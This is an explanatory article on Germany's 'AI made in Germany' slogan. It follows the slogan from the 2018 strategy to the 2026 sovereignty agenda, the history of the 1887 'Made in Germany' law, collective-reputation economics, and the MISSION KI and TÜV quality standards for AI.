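# "AI made in Germany": trustworthy AI as a national quality brand

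## What did the German government mean by "AI made in Germany"?

"AI made in Germany" is a slogan of German technology policy. The federal government adopted it in 2018 while writing its first national AI strategy, and stated the goal as follows: "'Artificial Intelligence (AI) made in Germany' is to become a globally recognised quality mark." The slogan was obviously modelled on "Made in Germany", the label on machine tools, cars and kitchen knives that many foreign buyers take as a sign of solid work. Variants of the slogan are still in use after two changes of government, but the aim has changed. In official papers from late 2026, the main idea is sovereignty, meaning control over the AI the country relies on.

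The slogan combines the ideas of an origin mark, a quality label and "trustworthy AI", which are easier to judge separately. An origin mark states the country where a product was made, but by itself does not certify quality. A quality label, in German a *Gütesiegel*, means that a product has met stated criteria, according to either an outside tester or the maker. "Trustworthy AI" describes the systems themselves. Its usual meaning comes from the 2019 ethics guidelines of a European Commission expert group, which set out requirements such as reliability, transparency, non-discrimination, data protection, security and human oversight.

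In the 2018 sentence, the German government wanted a mark of origin to serve as a quality label, but the sentence does not specify what German AI should be good at. German politicians have since most often answered that it should be trustworthy, though the 2018 texts are less definite.

### The key points and the strategy of 2018

The sentence appears in the German Federal Government's *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the cabinet adopted on 18 July. The key points open with thirteen goals. The quality mark is part of goal (a), alongside "leading global excellence" in research and application. Goal (b) is responsible use, and it cites European values such as human dignity, privacy and equality. Later in the document, the government explained the slogan somewhat differently, as "a special and specific approach to technology" that creates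 benefits for the country and society. The document does not reconcile this second meaning, a way of running a policy, with the first, a mark that buyers recognise on a product.

Four months later, the same sentence appeared word for word in the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), which the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour wrote together. This time the government sorted its goals under three equally ranked headings: making Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so safeguarding Germany's competitiveness; developing and using AI responsibly for the good of society; and integrating AI into society "in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms". It put the quality mark under the first heading. On the face of the text, the mark is a means of selling German technology, and responsible use is a separate duty that does not depend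 on the brand.

One of the July goals was to make AI systems verifiable and to prevent unlawful discrimination. Verifiability was about the closest that list came to a property a tester could check. The clause on verifiable systems is also missing from the November goals, where the corresponding sentence is about framework conditions for creating value and about benefits for citizens. The property that remains in the same group as the mark is IT security, so that nobody can manipulate or misuse the systems.

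Neither list of goals includes criteria for the mark, a body to award it, or a way to tell whether the world had recognised it, although the strategy sets numerical targets elsewhere. The government planned to spend around €3 billion by the end of 2025, starting with €500 million in the 2019 budget, and expected business, science and the federal states to at least double the total. It wanted at least 100 additional professorships, a national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs, "AI trainers" who would contact at least 1,000 companies a year, and 50 flagship applications for the environment. These plans appear in a summary titled "AI made in Germany", which lists no measure to set up a label. The slogan served as a name for the whole programme. As a mark, it seems to have expressed a hope that buyers would come to associate German AI with quality if Germany funded enough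 good research and brought it into enough good products. It was not until November 2025 that the federally funded project MISSION KI published a voluntary standard that a German AI product could meet.

Trust plays a smaller part in these texts than the later debate might suggest. In the key points, the German Federal Government counted "a well-founded trust" among the general public as one condition for using AI successfully, and wanted to base it on transparency about how the technology works. This meant trust within Germany, and the goals do not promise foreign customers that German systems would be more trustworthy than others. Neither the goals of the two documents nor the July account of Germany's situation mentions the British law of 1887 that brought "Made in Germany" into use, or how the label later came to be seen as praise.

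The kind of AI matters too. The German Federal Government distinguished "strong" AI, with intellectual capabilities equal to or beyond those of humans, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science, and it oriented its strategy to the weak kind. It listed five branches:

- deduction systems and machine-based proofs
- knowledge-based systems, which model the expertise of specialists
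- pattern analysis, including machine learning
- robotics
- interaction between humans and machines through language, images and gestures

This fitted the government's view of the market. In the key points it conceded that American and Asian companies dominated the linking of user data. It argued that competition over data from business processes and products was only beginning, and that Germany was well placed because of its manufacturing, logistics and skilled workforce. A mark for such products would have been close to the original "Made in Germany", because buyers who already trusted a German machine tool would have been asked to trust the software inside it. The general-purpose models that dominate AI in 2026 do not fit this approach well, and much of the slogan's later history consists of attempts to deal with them.

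### Europe, the moat and market share

The government had promised to revise the strategy early on, and did so in December 2020. The OECD describes the revision as a response to current developments, with new emphasis on the pandemic, environmental sustainability and climate protection. The label also changed, to "AI Made in Europe". This change was smaller than it looks, since the competitiveness goal of 2018 had already named "Germany and Europe" together, but it meant the label could no longer give German firms an advantage over French ones.

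The European version has since been justified by security of supply as well as quality. A motion in the current Bundestag, which is not a government text, calls for "AI made in Europe" on the ground that nobody should depend completely on the technology of individual non-European suppliers in a tense geopolitical situation. It also describes the combination of industrial strength and trustworthy AI as a central opportunity for Germany and Europe in global competition.

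Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital affairs, made the plainest case for trustworthiness as a selling point in a Bundestag debate on 20 March 2026. The debate was about the German law that implements the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Wildberger (2026) called safety a *Burggraben*, or moat, a word investors use for an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. He argued that trustworthiness is decisive in regulated sectors, where customers cannot buy a system that breaks the rules, however capable it is.

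The same speech contains a story that points the other way, about a founder whose first customer was American because the rules there were quicker. Both points can be true, since rules may protect a supplier who has already met them and still delay one who has not. A young company may need its first customer long before it benefits from the moat. The AI Act also binds anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based, so compliance alone cannot set a German supplier apart. A moat would have to come from doing better than the law demands, or from complying more cheaply than others can.

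Two months later, in May, the government returned to the national slogan when the federal research ministry, BMFTR (2026), presented its roadmaps for key technologies under the words "Zukunft made in Germany" (the future made in Germany). The ministry repeated the aim of generating 10 per cent of economic output with AI by 2030. The AI roadmap of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government's innovation programme, links "Made in Germany" to industrial AI. One of its milestones for 2030 is a substantially larger number of German AI products and applications, including alternatives to non-European ones. Another, according to the expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, is for around half of manufacturing companies to use AI in their core processes.

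The roadmap also introduces market share as a measure of the slogan's success. The 2018 goals had no such measure. The ministry describes its indicators as first examples that it will keep developing, so this one may not last. Market share is a sensible measure of competitiveness, but it reflects quality only indirectly and safety hardly at all, because a careless product can win customers from a careful one by being cheaper.

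### "Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030"

In 2018 the government wanted "leading global excellence". In August 2026 it was aiming for third place and had apparently given up on reaching the top, according to the news report *Bundesregierung will bei KI aufholen* (2026). It published its formal statement, "Deutschland als KI-Nation 2030" (Germany as an AI nation 2030), on 2 November for its annual digital summit in Berlin.

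Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), a critical blog post on the government's 39-page target picture, gives the fullest account of how that paper came about. The National Security Council commissioned it. A task force under Markus Richter, state secretary in the digital ministry, first met on 2 July, and six working groups inside the government drafted the paper by the autumn. The coalition agreement had already declared Germany an AI nation, but the government concedes in the paper that there had been no shared understanding of the term. The paper gives the term six dimensions: society, *Sicherheit* (both safety and security), application, infrastructure, frontier AI and talent. Under these the government lists 18 key measures. Hesse's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026) reports that the task force is to keep meeting at least once a quarter and monitor progress.

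Most of the targets that Grams IT lists for 2030 count users or capacity:

- at least 80 per cent of large companies, and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones, use AI
- at least 90 per cent of federal authorities have one AI application in productive use
- at least 80 per cent of the population use AI in everyday life
- data-centre capacity for AI grows to four times its 2025 level
- Germany has a stake in at least three European frontier AI labs

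None of these would measure whether buyers abroad think well of German AI or whether it is safe. A country could reach the first three using only American software.

The paper's central concept is sovereignty. The government aims for a "souveräne KI-Nation", as quoted in *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). In the strict sense, AI sovereignty is a country's ability to develop, run and control the AI it relies on without depending on a few foreign suppliers. Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus (2026), in *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*, define the broader notion of digital sovereignty similarly, as the ability of state, business and society to develop and use key technologies and critical infrastructure themselves. The Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, whose final report carries a foreword by the economics minister, prefers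 a softer definition of sovereignty as self-determined action without isolation from the rest of the world.

The 2018 brand was about the qualities of a product, such as trustworthiness, while sovereignty is about who can cut off access to it. Neither guarantees the other. A model from Heidelberg can be fully under German control and still make things up, and a decision in Washington could cut German users off from a reliable model made in San Francisco.

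It is hard to tell how much independence the government wants. *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), an analysis by the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a donation-funded digital-rights organisation, identifies four tracks in the government's paper: "sovereign" access to the most capable frontier models; models from Europe and partner countries as a fallback; highly specialised industrial models, where German firms have data and know-how that others lack; and research into new kinds of AI and chips, in the hope of overtaking the leaders. The Zentrum reads the first track as continued reliance on American suppliers under a new description, which meets the softer definition of sovereignty but not the strict one. The third track is closest to "AI made in Germany", since it relies on the same industrial strengths that the government had counted on in 2018.

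The Zentrum's main complaint is about substance. Only ministries sat on the task force, and much of their output is existing plans relabelled as AI policy. Even the planned AI safety institute had been announced earlier, and the Zentrum warns that it could become little more than a name and a few posts pooled on paper at the federal cybersecurity office. The new projects so far lack money or legal force. As Grams IT points out, the paper expressly states that its targets and measures imply no funding decisions. The 2018 strategy, though vague about the mark, did specify a sum of money.

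The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie is most puzzled that the AI Act and related European laws hardly appear, although they are the strongest tools available for shaping how companies use AI. This would be an odd gap for a brand built on trustworthiness, because those laws make its requirements binding. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the news site netzpolitik.org, adds that the government is working in Brussels to weaken the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, so that AI companies can train models on personal data. In the key points of 2018, the government had praised that regulation as a reliable legal framework for innovative AI.

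Wildberger had responded to such doubts at the summit, a day before the Zentrum published its analysis. He divided the debate into a "Team Ja" and a "Team Nein". *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026) reports that he placed those who point to the risks of AI in the second and invited everyone to join the first. According to the Zentrum's summary, he argued that prosperity, democracy and Germany's values all depend on mastering the technology, so the country must speed up now to have the chance to attend to everything else later. In March, by contrast, he had presented safety as the way to win customers.

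## How did "Made in Germany" become a sign of quality?

When the German government set out in 2018 to turn an origin mark into a quality mark for AI, it had a precedent in "Made in Germany". According to the usual account, British manufacturers in the 1880s were losing customers to cheap German imitations, so Parliament made foreign firms stamp their goods with the country of origin so that patriotic buyers would avoid them. Instead, buyers found that the goods were good and began to ask for the stamp. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle gives roughly this version in *'Made in Germany'* (2012), an article for the law's 125th anniversary.

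Parts of the story are true, but the law did not require a stamp on every import, and stamping a knife does not improve its quality.

### What the Act of 1887 did

The Merchandise Marks Act was a law against fraud. *'Hidden' British Protectionism* (Harvey, 2021), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, reconstructs it from parliamentary papers and newspapers. Anyone who applied a false description to goods, or sold goods under one, faced a substantial fine or up to two years' hard labour. The description could be false about weight, quantity, material or method of manufacture, as well as place of origin. Customs officers could also seize suspect goods at the port.

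The main pressure for the law came from the Cutlers' Company of Sheffield, which had complained for years about inferior German blades sold as Sheffield steel. Its deputies petitioned the Board of Trade in February 1887 and then advised on the drafting. Some supporters wanted protection from foreign competition, but committed free traders also backed the law because they saw it as a measure against cheating.

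Goods with no description could still enter Britain freely. British manufacturers complained that merchants imported blank goods and added misleading marks after customs. In 1890 the Conservative MP Howard Vincent proposed stamping every foreign import "made abroad". A select committee rejected the idea, so a German cutler who feared the "Made in Germany" mark could still avoid it by shipping plain blades.

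The words "Made in Germany" spread anyway because of how customs officers interpreted the law. They would stop a bale labelled "Superfine black silk, 36 yards" if it came from a non-English-speaking country and the label did not name the origin, even though nothing on the label was false. English words on foreign goods counted as an indirect claim that the goods were British, as Howard Payn explained in an 1888 legal guide, excerpted in the online collection German History Intersections as *"Made in Germany" was Made in Britain (1887)*. Even "patent", "warranted", "& Co." or a measurement in yards could be enough. Sellers could avoid the problem by adding a plain statement such as "manufactured in Germany".

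An exporter who described goods in English therefore also had to state where they came from. According to customs evidence that Harvey cites, officers stopped most of the goods held in 1888 and 1889 because of their English descriptions, not because of fraudulent marks. Germany accounted for nearly half of all stoppages in the first year, although it supplied less than a tenth of British imports. Officers let most American goods through because English on an American label did not mislead buyers.

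### Did the label sell German goods?

Many people at the time thought Britain's Merchandise Marks Act of 1887 had helped German exporters. In 1890 the British consul general in Berlin reported that foreign buyers often asked for goods marked "made in Germany". The journalist Ernest Williams made the complaint famous with his book *Made in Germany* (1896), which called the Act a free advertisement for German manufactures. In 1933 the historian Ross Hoffman also argued that the law had shown British and colonial consumers the quality of German goods. But Kenric Murray of the London Chamber of Commerce told a committee in 1890 that purchasers cared about price and quality and not at all about nationality. Williams himself blamed Britain's troubles mostly on foreign tariffs, subsidised transport and better technical education abroad.

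None of them had the numbers to settle it. Harvey copied trade figures by hand from the original returns and ran two main tests. In the first, he used British imports from eleven countries between 1875 and 1900 to test whether imports from Germany and Belgium departed from the general pattern after the Act. Customs stopped goods from these two countries out of proportion to their trade. The model controls for export prices, each exporter's openness to trade, fixed differences between countries such as distance, and shocks that hit all countries in the same year.

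Imports from the two countries did not fall. If anything they rose, both in total and in five of the six product groups that Harvey examined separately, though among those groups the rise was statistically significant only for wine. A separate monthly series shows that manufactured imports dipped during 1888 but soon recovered. These figures are good evidence that the Act failed to keep German goods out, but weak evidence that it advertised them. They also omit the cutlery trade, which started the quarrel, because the British returns did not list German cutlery separately.

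The second test concerns India, Britain's largest export market. Germany's share of Indian imports rose from about 0.3 per cent in 1888 to 2.5 per cent in 1890, while Britain's fell from 79 per cent in 1887 to 70 per cent by 1892. Harvey estimates that the Act raised German and Belgian exports to India by about 500 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 68 to 2,045 per cent. Harvey thinks the estimate is probably too high, since German exporters were already expanding in Asia. Subsidised German steamers may also have contributed, and allowing for the line that began calling at Bombay in the early 1890s lowers the estimate to 429 per cent.

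Even a large effect in India may have had little to do with reputation. British customs also inspected goods that were only changing ships in London or Liverpool. One shipment of Belgian gloves, stopped at Folkestone over the word "Neptune" on the label, missed its sailing by three weeks, and the shipper lost that customer's business. Exporters responded by sending goods direct, and the share of German exports that passed through Britain fell from 16 per cent to 6 per cent by 1895. Harvey takes this to be the main way the effect came about, and it would not have depended on buyers in Bombay reading the labels. The clearest effect in the figures is the damage Britain did to its own re-export trade.

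In 1902, the Bacon Curers Association in England took several English merchants to court for selling English goods as "Made in Germany". *Article from the Austrian Patent Office Journal (1902)*, reproduced by German History Intersections, reports the case and cites the view of the *Kreuzzeitung*, a conservative Prussian newspaper, that a mark meant as a deterrent had become a recommendation. The newspaper was hardly neutral, and one lawsuit can't show how widespread the practice was. Still, people rarely fake a label that hurts sales, so some English traders evidently thought by then that this one was worth money.

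### What made the goods better

Before "Made in Germany" became a sign of quality, foreigners often associated Germany with shoddy products and unfair trade, according to German History Intersections' *Made in Germany*. In 1859 the academic Leone Levi told the Royal Society of Arts that German firms were damaging British reputations by putting British marks on inferior goods. Germany also did not join the Paris Convention of 1883, the first broad treaty on trademarks and patents, until 1903. Harvey compares Germany in this period to developing countries today, which have little interest in protecting established names because they have few of their own.

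The improvement seems to have come trade by trade. Werner Abelshauser, an economic historian at Bielefeld, told DW that German mechanical engineering was already ahead of the British when the Act was passed, even though the law's supporters had cheap copies of Sheffield knives in mind. If he is right, some German industries were making high-quality goods before the label was introduced.

The British sources most often attribute German success to technical education. Williams gave it a large part, and commissioners were studying it in Germany in 1897. Later historians add causes that have less to do with the product, so a rising market share is weak evidence of rising quality. Harvey notes that many of them point to marketing, trade credit and customer service. John Brown found that German cotton firms took British market share despite fairly high wages and no obvious technological lead. According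 to Steven Webb, tariffs and cartels made heavy investment in steel less risky.

Abelshauser dates the label's real triumph to after the Second World War, when German firms specialised in custom-built machines and installations while American industry focused on mass production. That is half a century later than the bacon case. Both dates can be right if the mark was first respected in some trades and only later for German industry as a whole.

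The Act may also have helped by letting exporters leave goods unmarked, so that those who expected to gain from the mark had the most reason to use it. John Kay, who spoke for a large Glasgow textile importer, complained in 1890 that German manufacturers put their names on goods whenever he let them. If only the stronger, more confident makers marked their goods, the marked goods would have been better than German goods in general. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would explain how a mark meant to shame German goods could become a recommendation fairly quickly.

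### Sharing a name

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1996) formally modelled why buyers judge a firm by a group it belongs to, such as its country. A group's reputation reflects the average past behaviour of its members, and buyers rely on it because they know only part of any one member's record. Buyers who knew each firm's full record could ignore the group's reputation, but firms would have no reason to behave well if buyers knew nothing about them individually.

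In the working-paper version, Tirole (1993) divides suppliers into those who never cheat, those who always do, and opportunists who weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the loss of future trust. Widespread honesty and widespread cheating can each sustain themselves. When most suppliers are honest, buyers trust anyone without a known offence, so opportunists have reason to keep a clean record. When most cheat, buyers place little trust even in suppliers with a clean record, so opportunists do better by cheating.

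In the model, a single period in which cheating becomes more profitable can also do lasting damage. The opportunists cheat, and because their records are now damaged, they have less to lose and keep cheating. Buyers can't reliably tell newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, from the earlier cheats, so they distrust both. The newcomers then have little reason to be honest. Tirole calls this the "original sin" of the elders. A short crackdown does not undo it, because recovery takes a long enough run of good behaviour. This fits a German reputation that improved over decades better than one that changed suddenly because of a label.

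Haucap, Wey and Barmbold (1997), in *Location choice as a signal for product quality*, used "Made in Germany" as their example and added a reason why a firm's location can itself indicate quality. A follow-up paper, *Location costs, product quality, and implicit franchise contracts* (1998), sets out conditions under which makers of good products settle in an expensive country and makers of poor ones in a cheap country. High running costs are worthwhile only for a firm that can keep charging a high price, and the cost of leaving stops it from passing off poor products as good ones once and then moving away. Haucap's later *Standortwahl als Franchisingproblem* (1999) compares the country to a franchise chain because firms pay taxes and in return get infrastructure and the use of a brand name.

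Unlike a franchise chain, which can expel a bad restaurant, a country can't easily expel a bad manufacturer. An invented example of ten equal-sized firms sharing a mark shows why this matters. High quality costs each firm €10 more per unit. Buyers can't tell the firms apart, so they pay every firm the same premium, which is €30 times the share of firms that make high-quality products.

| Firms making high quality | Premium per unit | Each high-quality firm nets | Each cheat nets |
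|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €30 | €20 | – |
| 9 | €27 | €17 | €27 |
| 5 | €15 | €5 | €15 |
| 0 | €0 | – | €0 |

A firm that cheats saves €10 and lowers the premium by €3, so it gains €7 whatever the others do. The other nine lose €3 each. If every firm follows its own interest, all ten end up with nothing instead of €20 each. With only two firms, neither would be tempted to cheat, because cheating would save a firm €10 but lower its own premium by €15.

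Inspection can also change the result, even if it doesn't catch every cheat. Suppose a cheat who gets caught loses the mark and with it the whole premium. If the other nine stay honest, cheating then pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 7 in 27, or about 26 per cent.

### The Volkswagen test

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used the scandal as a natural experiment on the other German carmakers. They compared the change in those makers' performance after the scandal with the change at other manufacturers, and combined this with a model of what buyers are willing to pay for a car. Buyers valued the other German makers' vehicles $2,057 less on average, which reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6 per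 cent.

That is a very large penalty for someone else's fraud. Its estimated size depends on the demand model and on how well the comparison group shows what would have happened without the scandal. Some buyers may also have come to distrust German diesel technology in particular, not German products in general. But the effect is in the direction the theory predicts, and the main culprit was the country's largest carmaker, so it had far more influence than one firm in ten.

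The label as a whole seems to have survived. In March 2025, Unfried and Ritter surveyed 20,000 adults in ten countries for the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (*"Made In"-Labels*, 2025). "Made in Germany" came first of twelve labels, just ahead of Switzerland's, and 65 per cent said it would make them more likely to buy. The news agency dpa reported that 66 per cent trust the label (*Made in Germany enjoys utmost trust around the world*, 2025), but the question was only whether German manufacturers use the words as the respondent understands them.

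People's opinions of country labels may not determine what they buy. The same respondents ranked quality and price as the most important criteria in a purchase, with the country of manufacture well behind. The German label's reputation also varies by product. People mostly associate it with cars, and it did well for household appliances, but for electrical devices the United States and Japan led, with China close behind.

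### Who may use the mark today

Manufacturers decide for themselves whether to label a product "Made in Germany", and no office awards the label. *Made in Germany*, an explainer on the portal deutschland.de, says it lacks the fixed rules of a real quality seal. The Act against Unfair Competition limits its use by forbidding manufacturers to mislead buyers. According to *Legal basis*, a trade association's summary for watch and jewellery makers, parts of the work may happen abroad, but the last essential step, which gives the product its quality, must take place in Germany. The summary relies on a 1973 Federal Court of Justice ruling.

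How much German work is enough depends on the case. A leaflet from the IHK, the chamber of industry and commerce, gives 45 per cent of the value added as a guide but warns that a court might accept much less. In 2003 a Stuttgart court ruled against a computer seller that had only checked and assembled the parts in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice let a similar judgment stand in *Wettbewerbsverstoß* (2014), a dispute between two condom producers, one of which bought ready-shaped condoms from abroad and processed them further in its German plant. Rivals have an obvious motive to bring such cases, much as the Sheffield cutlers did.

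Buyers understand the mark more loosely than the judges do. In Unfried and Ritter's survey, the two most common answers to what "Made in" means were final assembly and quality control, though neither reached 50 per cent. The Stuttgart court found roughly these same steps insufficient to justify the mark.

German law thus requires the stated origin to be true but leaves quality to the maker. A factory may lawfully label a bad kettle "Made in Germany" if it made the kettle there. In the worked example, the courts would keep an eleventh firm from abroad out of the group but would do nothing if one of the ten cheated on quality.

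### When an origin mark informs buyers

An origin mark tells buyers something about quality when most of the following hold:

- Buyers can't judge the product well before they pay, but they, or someone they listen to, find out later. Without the later discovery good makers never earn a better name than bad ones.
- Makers in the country resemble one another in quality, and differ from makers elsewhere, for a reason tied to the place, such as training or the cost of producing there.
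- The work that decides quality happens in the country named. A mark based on final assembly says little about a product whose important parts come from abroad.
- Somebody can detect a bad maker and make it pay, whether by taking away the mark or by steering customers elsewhere. The more firms share the name, the less each of them loses by spoiling it.
- False use of the mark is risky, so that outsiders can't borrow the reputation as the English merchants allegedly did in 1902.
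- The country has a record in that kind of product. Respect for German cars has not given German electronics the same standing.

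## What must an AI system show to earn a German quality label, and does that make it safer?

Germany has no single quality label for AI. Companies can choose between a free standard that they can use to assess themselves and several private test marks from the TÜV organisations, which are best known in Germany for inspecting cars. The free standard comes closest to the mark the government wanted in 2018, because a federal ministry paid for it and its developers originally promised a seal.

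### From a promised seal to a test report

VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, produced an early set of testable criteria. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote them up in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, with experts from companies including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and BASF. Their specification, VDE SPEC 90012, grades a product from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It sets no minimum grade, so a product with poor grades can still carry an accurate label, as an inefficient fridge carries an energy label, and buyers decide what they will accept. In 2024 VDE followed it with a specification developed jointly with the engineers' association IEEE and the French initiative Positive AI.

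The seal came from a separate project, MISSION KI, which Volker Wissing, then the digital minister, announced in November 2023. According to *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press release from project partner Fraunhofer IAIS, the partners would develop and try out test standards and then establish a voluntary seal. The seal was meant to set minimum requirements for systems that face only a transparency duty under the AI Act. Wissing said in the release that "AI made in Germany" could become an international competitive advantage if domestic companies found it easier to bring good, safe and powerful applications to market.

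Two years later the partners presented a standard and an online testing portal. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a company that completes the procedure gets a test report it can show to investors, customers and public buyers. The announcement does not mention a seal. Fraunhofer IAIS's web page *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* still has the heading "Voluntary AI quality label", but the text below it is about a minimum quality standard.

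It seems nobody ever received a MISSION KI seal. The partners have not published how many systems have been assessed, and the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases for the standard. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) did test the methods in its *TrustifAI* project, in five medical fields including skin cancer detection and planning for ambulance services. Some of these uses would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, which makes them odd test cases for a standard that ended up covering only systems below that threshold.

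Federal funding ended in December 2025. acatech's *MISSION KI*, the project page of the academy that led the work, puts it at €32.5 million, which also paid for data sharing and a start-up programme. The page names no successor. The software behind the portal is open source, and VDE was selling help with assessments in early 2026, so companies can still use the standard. It is less clear who would revise the criteria if, for example, someone found a new way to attack image recognition systems.

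### How the MISSION KI standard works

The fullest public description of the standard is *MISSION KI*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue. An assessment starts with a description of the system's purpose, main components and interfaces, and the setting in which it will run. The company then carries out a protection needs analysis, asking how much harm a failure would do and rating the need for each requirement as high, moderate or low, which sets the target before grading begins.

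The requirements fall under six quality dimensions. For an invented camera system that looks for cracks in gear wheels, they might raise the following questions:

| Dimension | Question for the camera system |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does it still find cracks when the parts are oily or the light changes? |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Could someone tamper with the images so that bad parts pass? |
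| Data quality, protection and governance | Do the training images cover all relevant defects, with correct labels? |
| Transparency | Can an inspector find out why the system rejected a part? |
| Human oversight and control | Can a worker overrule the system or stop it? |
| Non-discrimination | Probably none, because the system does not judge people |

The company may drop a dimension, wholly or in part, under conditions set out in the protection needs analysis. It could therefore probably drop non-discrimination here, as the OECD says is largely the case for an AI that optimises power distribution. It must keep reliability for every use.

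The dimensions are too abstract to test directly, so the standard breaks each one down into criteria, the criteria into indicators, and the indicators into observables, which are things an assessor can check. This is the "VCIO" method (values, criteria, indicators, observables) that VDE SPEC 90012 also uses. One chain in the older specification runs as follows:

- The value is reliability.
- The criterion is robustness and reliability in operation.
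- The indicator is whether the company's management of the system can cope with changes in its surroundings.
- The observable is how the company monitors and tests the system. Continuous monitoring and testing across the full range of conditions earns an A, occasional testing an F, and neither a G.

MISSION KI uses four grades, from A for the strongest fulfilment to D for a requirement the system does not meet. The company backs its grades with documents and technical tests, then combines them into a rating for each criterion. The system passes only if every criterion reaches the level that its protection need implies, which is an A when the need is high.

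Suppose the gear wheels go into wind turbines, where a missed crack could wreck a gearbox. The company rates the need for performance and robustness as high. Its tests go well, but it has tried the camera on oily parts only a few times, so the criterion gets a B. The system fails, even if every other criterion gets an A.

How strict this is depends on how the grades combine. VDE SPEC 90012 (Hauschke and Hildebrandt) gives an A zero points and a G six, and takes the rounded average. On the criterion for reliability by design, which has eight indicators, a product with seven As and one G would average 0.75 points, which rounds to 1 and counts as a B. The specification treats some indicators as necessary conditions, and a G on any of those gives the whole criterion a G. For the others, good paperwork elsewhere can offset a complete failure. The OECD entry gives MISSION KI's pass mark but not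 its formula, so it is unclear whether a strong result can offset a weak one there too.

### The TÜV marks

A company that wants a mark for its marketing can go to a TÜV. TÜV SÜD has created one for AI systems that are not subject to the AI Act's strict requirements, according to Valve World Expo's trade-press report *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*. The first uses include software that saves energy by controlling automatic sliding doors, and driverless vehicles that move goods inside warehouses and factories. A driverless vehicle can hurt someone, so "low-risk" is best read as a legal category, not as a claim that nothing can go wrong.

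TÜV Saarland has its own seal for tested AI applications. Its *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) requires companies to have suitable processes for development and testing, monitor the system in operation, log relevant events and keep the logs for a reasonable time. TÜV Saarland advertises that its name guarantees an independent test, which a MISSION KI report by itself does not.

The TÜV organisations plan to start a joint certification programme in 2027. manage it's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* lists three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, a care project. Customers can choose separately from three modules: AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. The amount of evidence they must provide depends on the use and its risk. Buyers will therefore need to know which module a system with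 the mark has passed. In late November, Hesse (2026) reported in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that the test criteria were not yet final and that lessons from the pilots still had to be added.

The TÜV organisations justify the programme partly with their own survey, in which 55 per cent of respondents trusted independent testing organisations to check AI reliably and only 6 per cent trusted the makers. The TÜVs stand to benefit from that result, but the gap is wide enough to be a problem for a standard that lets makers assess their own systems.

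### Is a system that passes safer?

Assessment probably makes a system somewhat safer if the company had not thought much about testing before. A small firm that works through the MISSION KI catalogue has to write down what its system is for, consider what would happen if it failed, and collect evidence that it works. Some firms will find faults that way. It also makes sense to set the targets according to how the system will be used, because this directs effort to the failures that would matter most. However, nobody appears to have compared the failure rates of assessed and unassessed systems, so this conclusion is based on how the procedure works, not on its results.

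The standard's best safety feature may be that results expire. A result applies only to the version that the company assessed, and it becomes invalid if the system's purpose changes, someone significantly modifies the system, or conditions drift from those in the assessment. A camera system trained to find cracks under old factory lamps may do worse under new ones, and a permanent certificate would not reflect this. But the safeguard depends on the company noticing the change and admitting that its result has lapsed, which is a good reason to require monitoring and logs, as TÜV Saarland does.

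The main weakness is that a company can rate its own protection needs, grade its own system and decide whether to involve anyone from outside. In the example, the maker of the crack detector could respond to its B by improving the camera, or it could decide that the protection need was only moderate after all. According to the OECD entry, the standard encourages documentation so that others can check the ratings, but outside validation is optional. Even when a company pays for help, the helper may not be an independent examiner. In VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the association offers to guide customers through the whole process and document the results jointly with them, which is useful consulting but not an inspection.

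Self-assessment is easier to defend for systems that can do little harm. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on licensed bodies that would test AI systems, accepts that a developer's internal tests are sometimes enough. It cites a survey whose respondents found such bodies useful mainly for high-risk uses, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight falls short. An outside audit of every sliding door would waste money. But a shared label also has to keep careless makers out, and MISSION KI has little means of doing that without an outside check or a revocable seal.

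A buyer also learns less from a pass than it might seem. The OECD calls the outcome a plausibility check, meaning that the documented measures appear appropriate for the needs identified. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk. A factory manager who buys the camera would presumably like to know how many cracked gears per 10,000 it will miss, but a pass does not provide that number. The monitoring indicator in VDE SPEC 90012 has the same limit. It measures how often a company tests its system rather than how often the system fails, so a diligent company with a mediocre product could score well.

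### Above the high-risk threshold

The voluntary MISSION KI standard is for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk category. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit, must meet the Act's binding requirements. Their makers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements overlap heavily with the six dimensions of MISSION KI, which draws on the same European ethics guidelines, so the standard's developers present it as preparation for the law.

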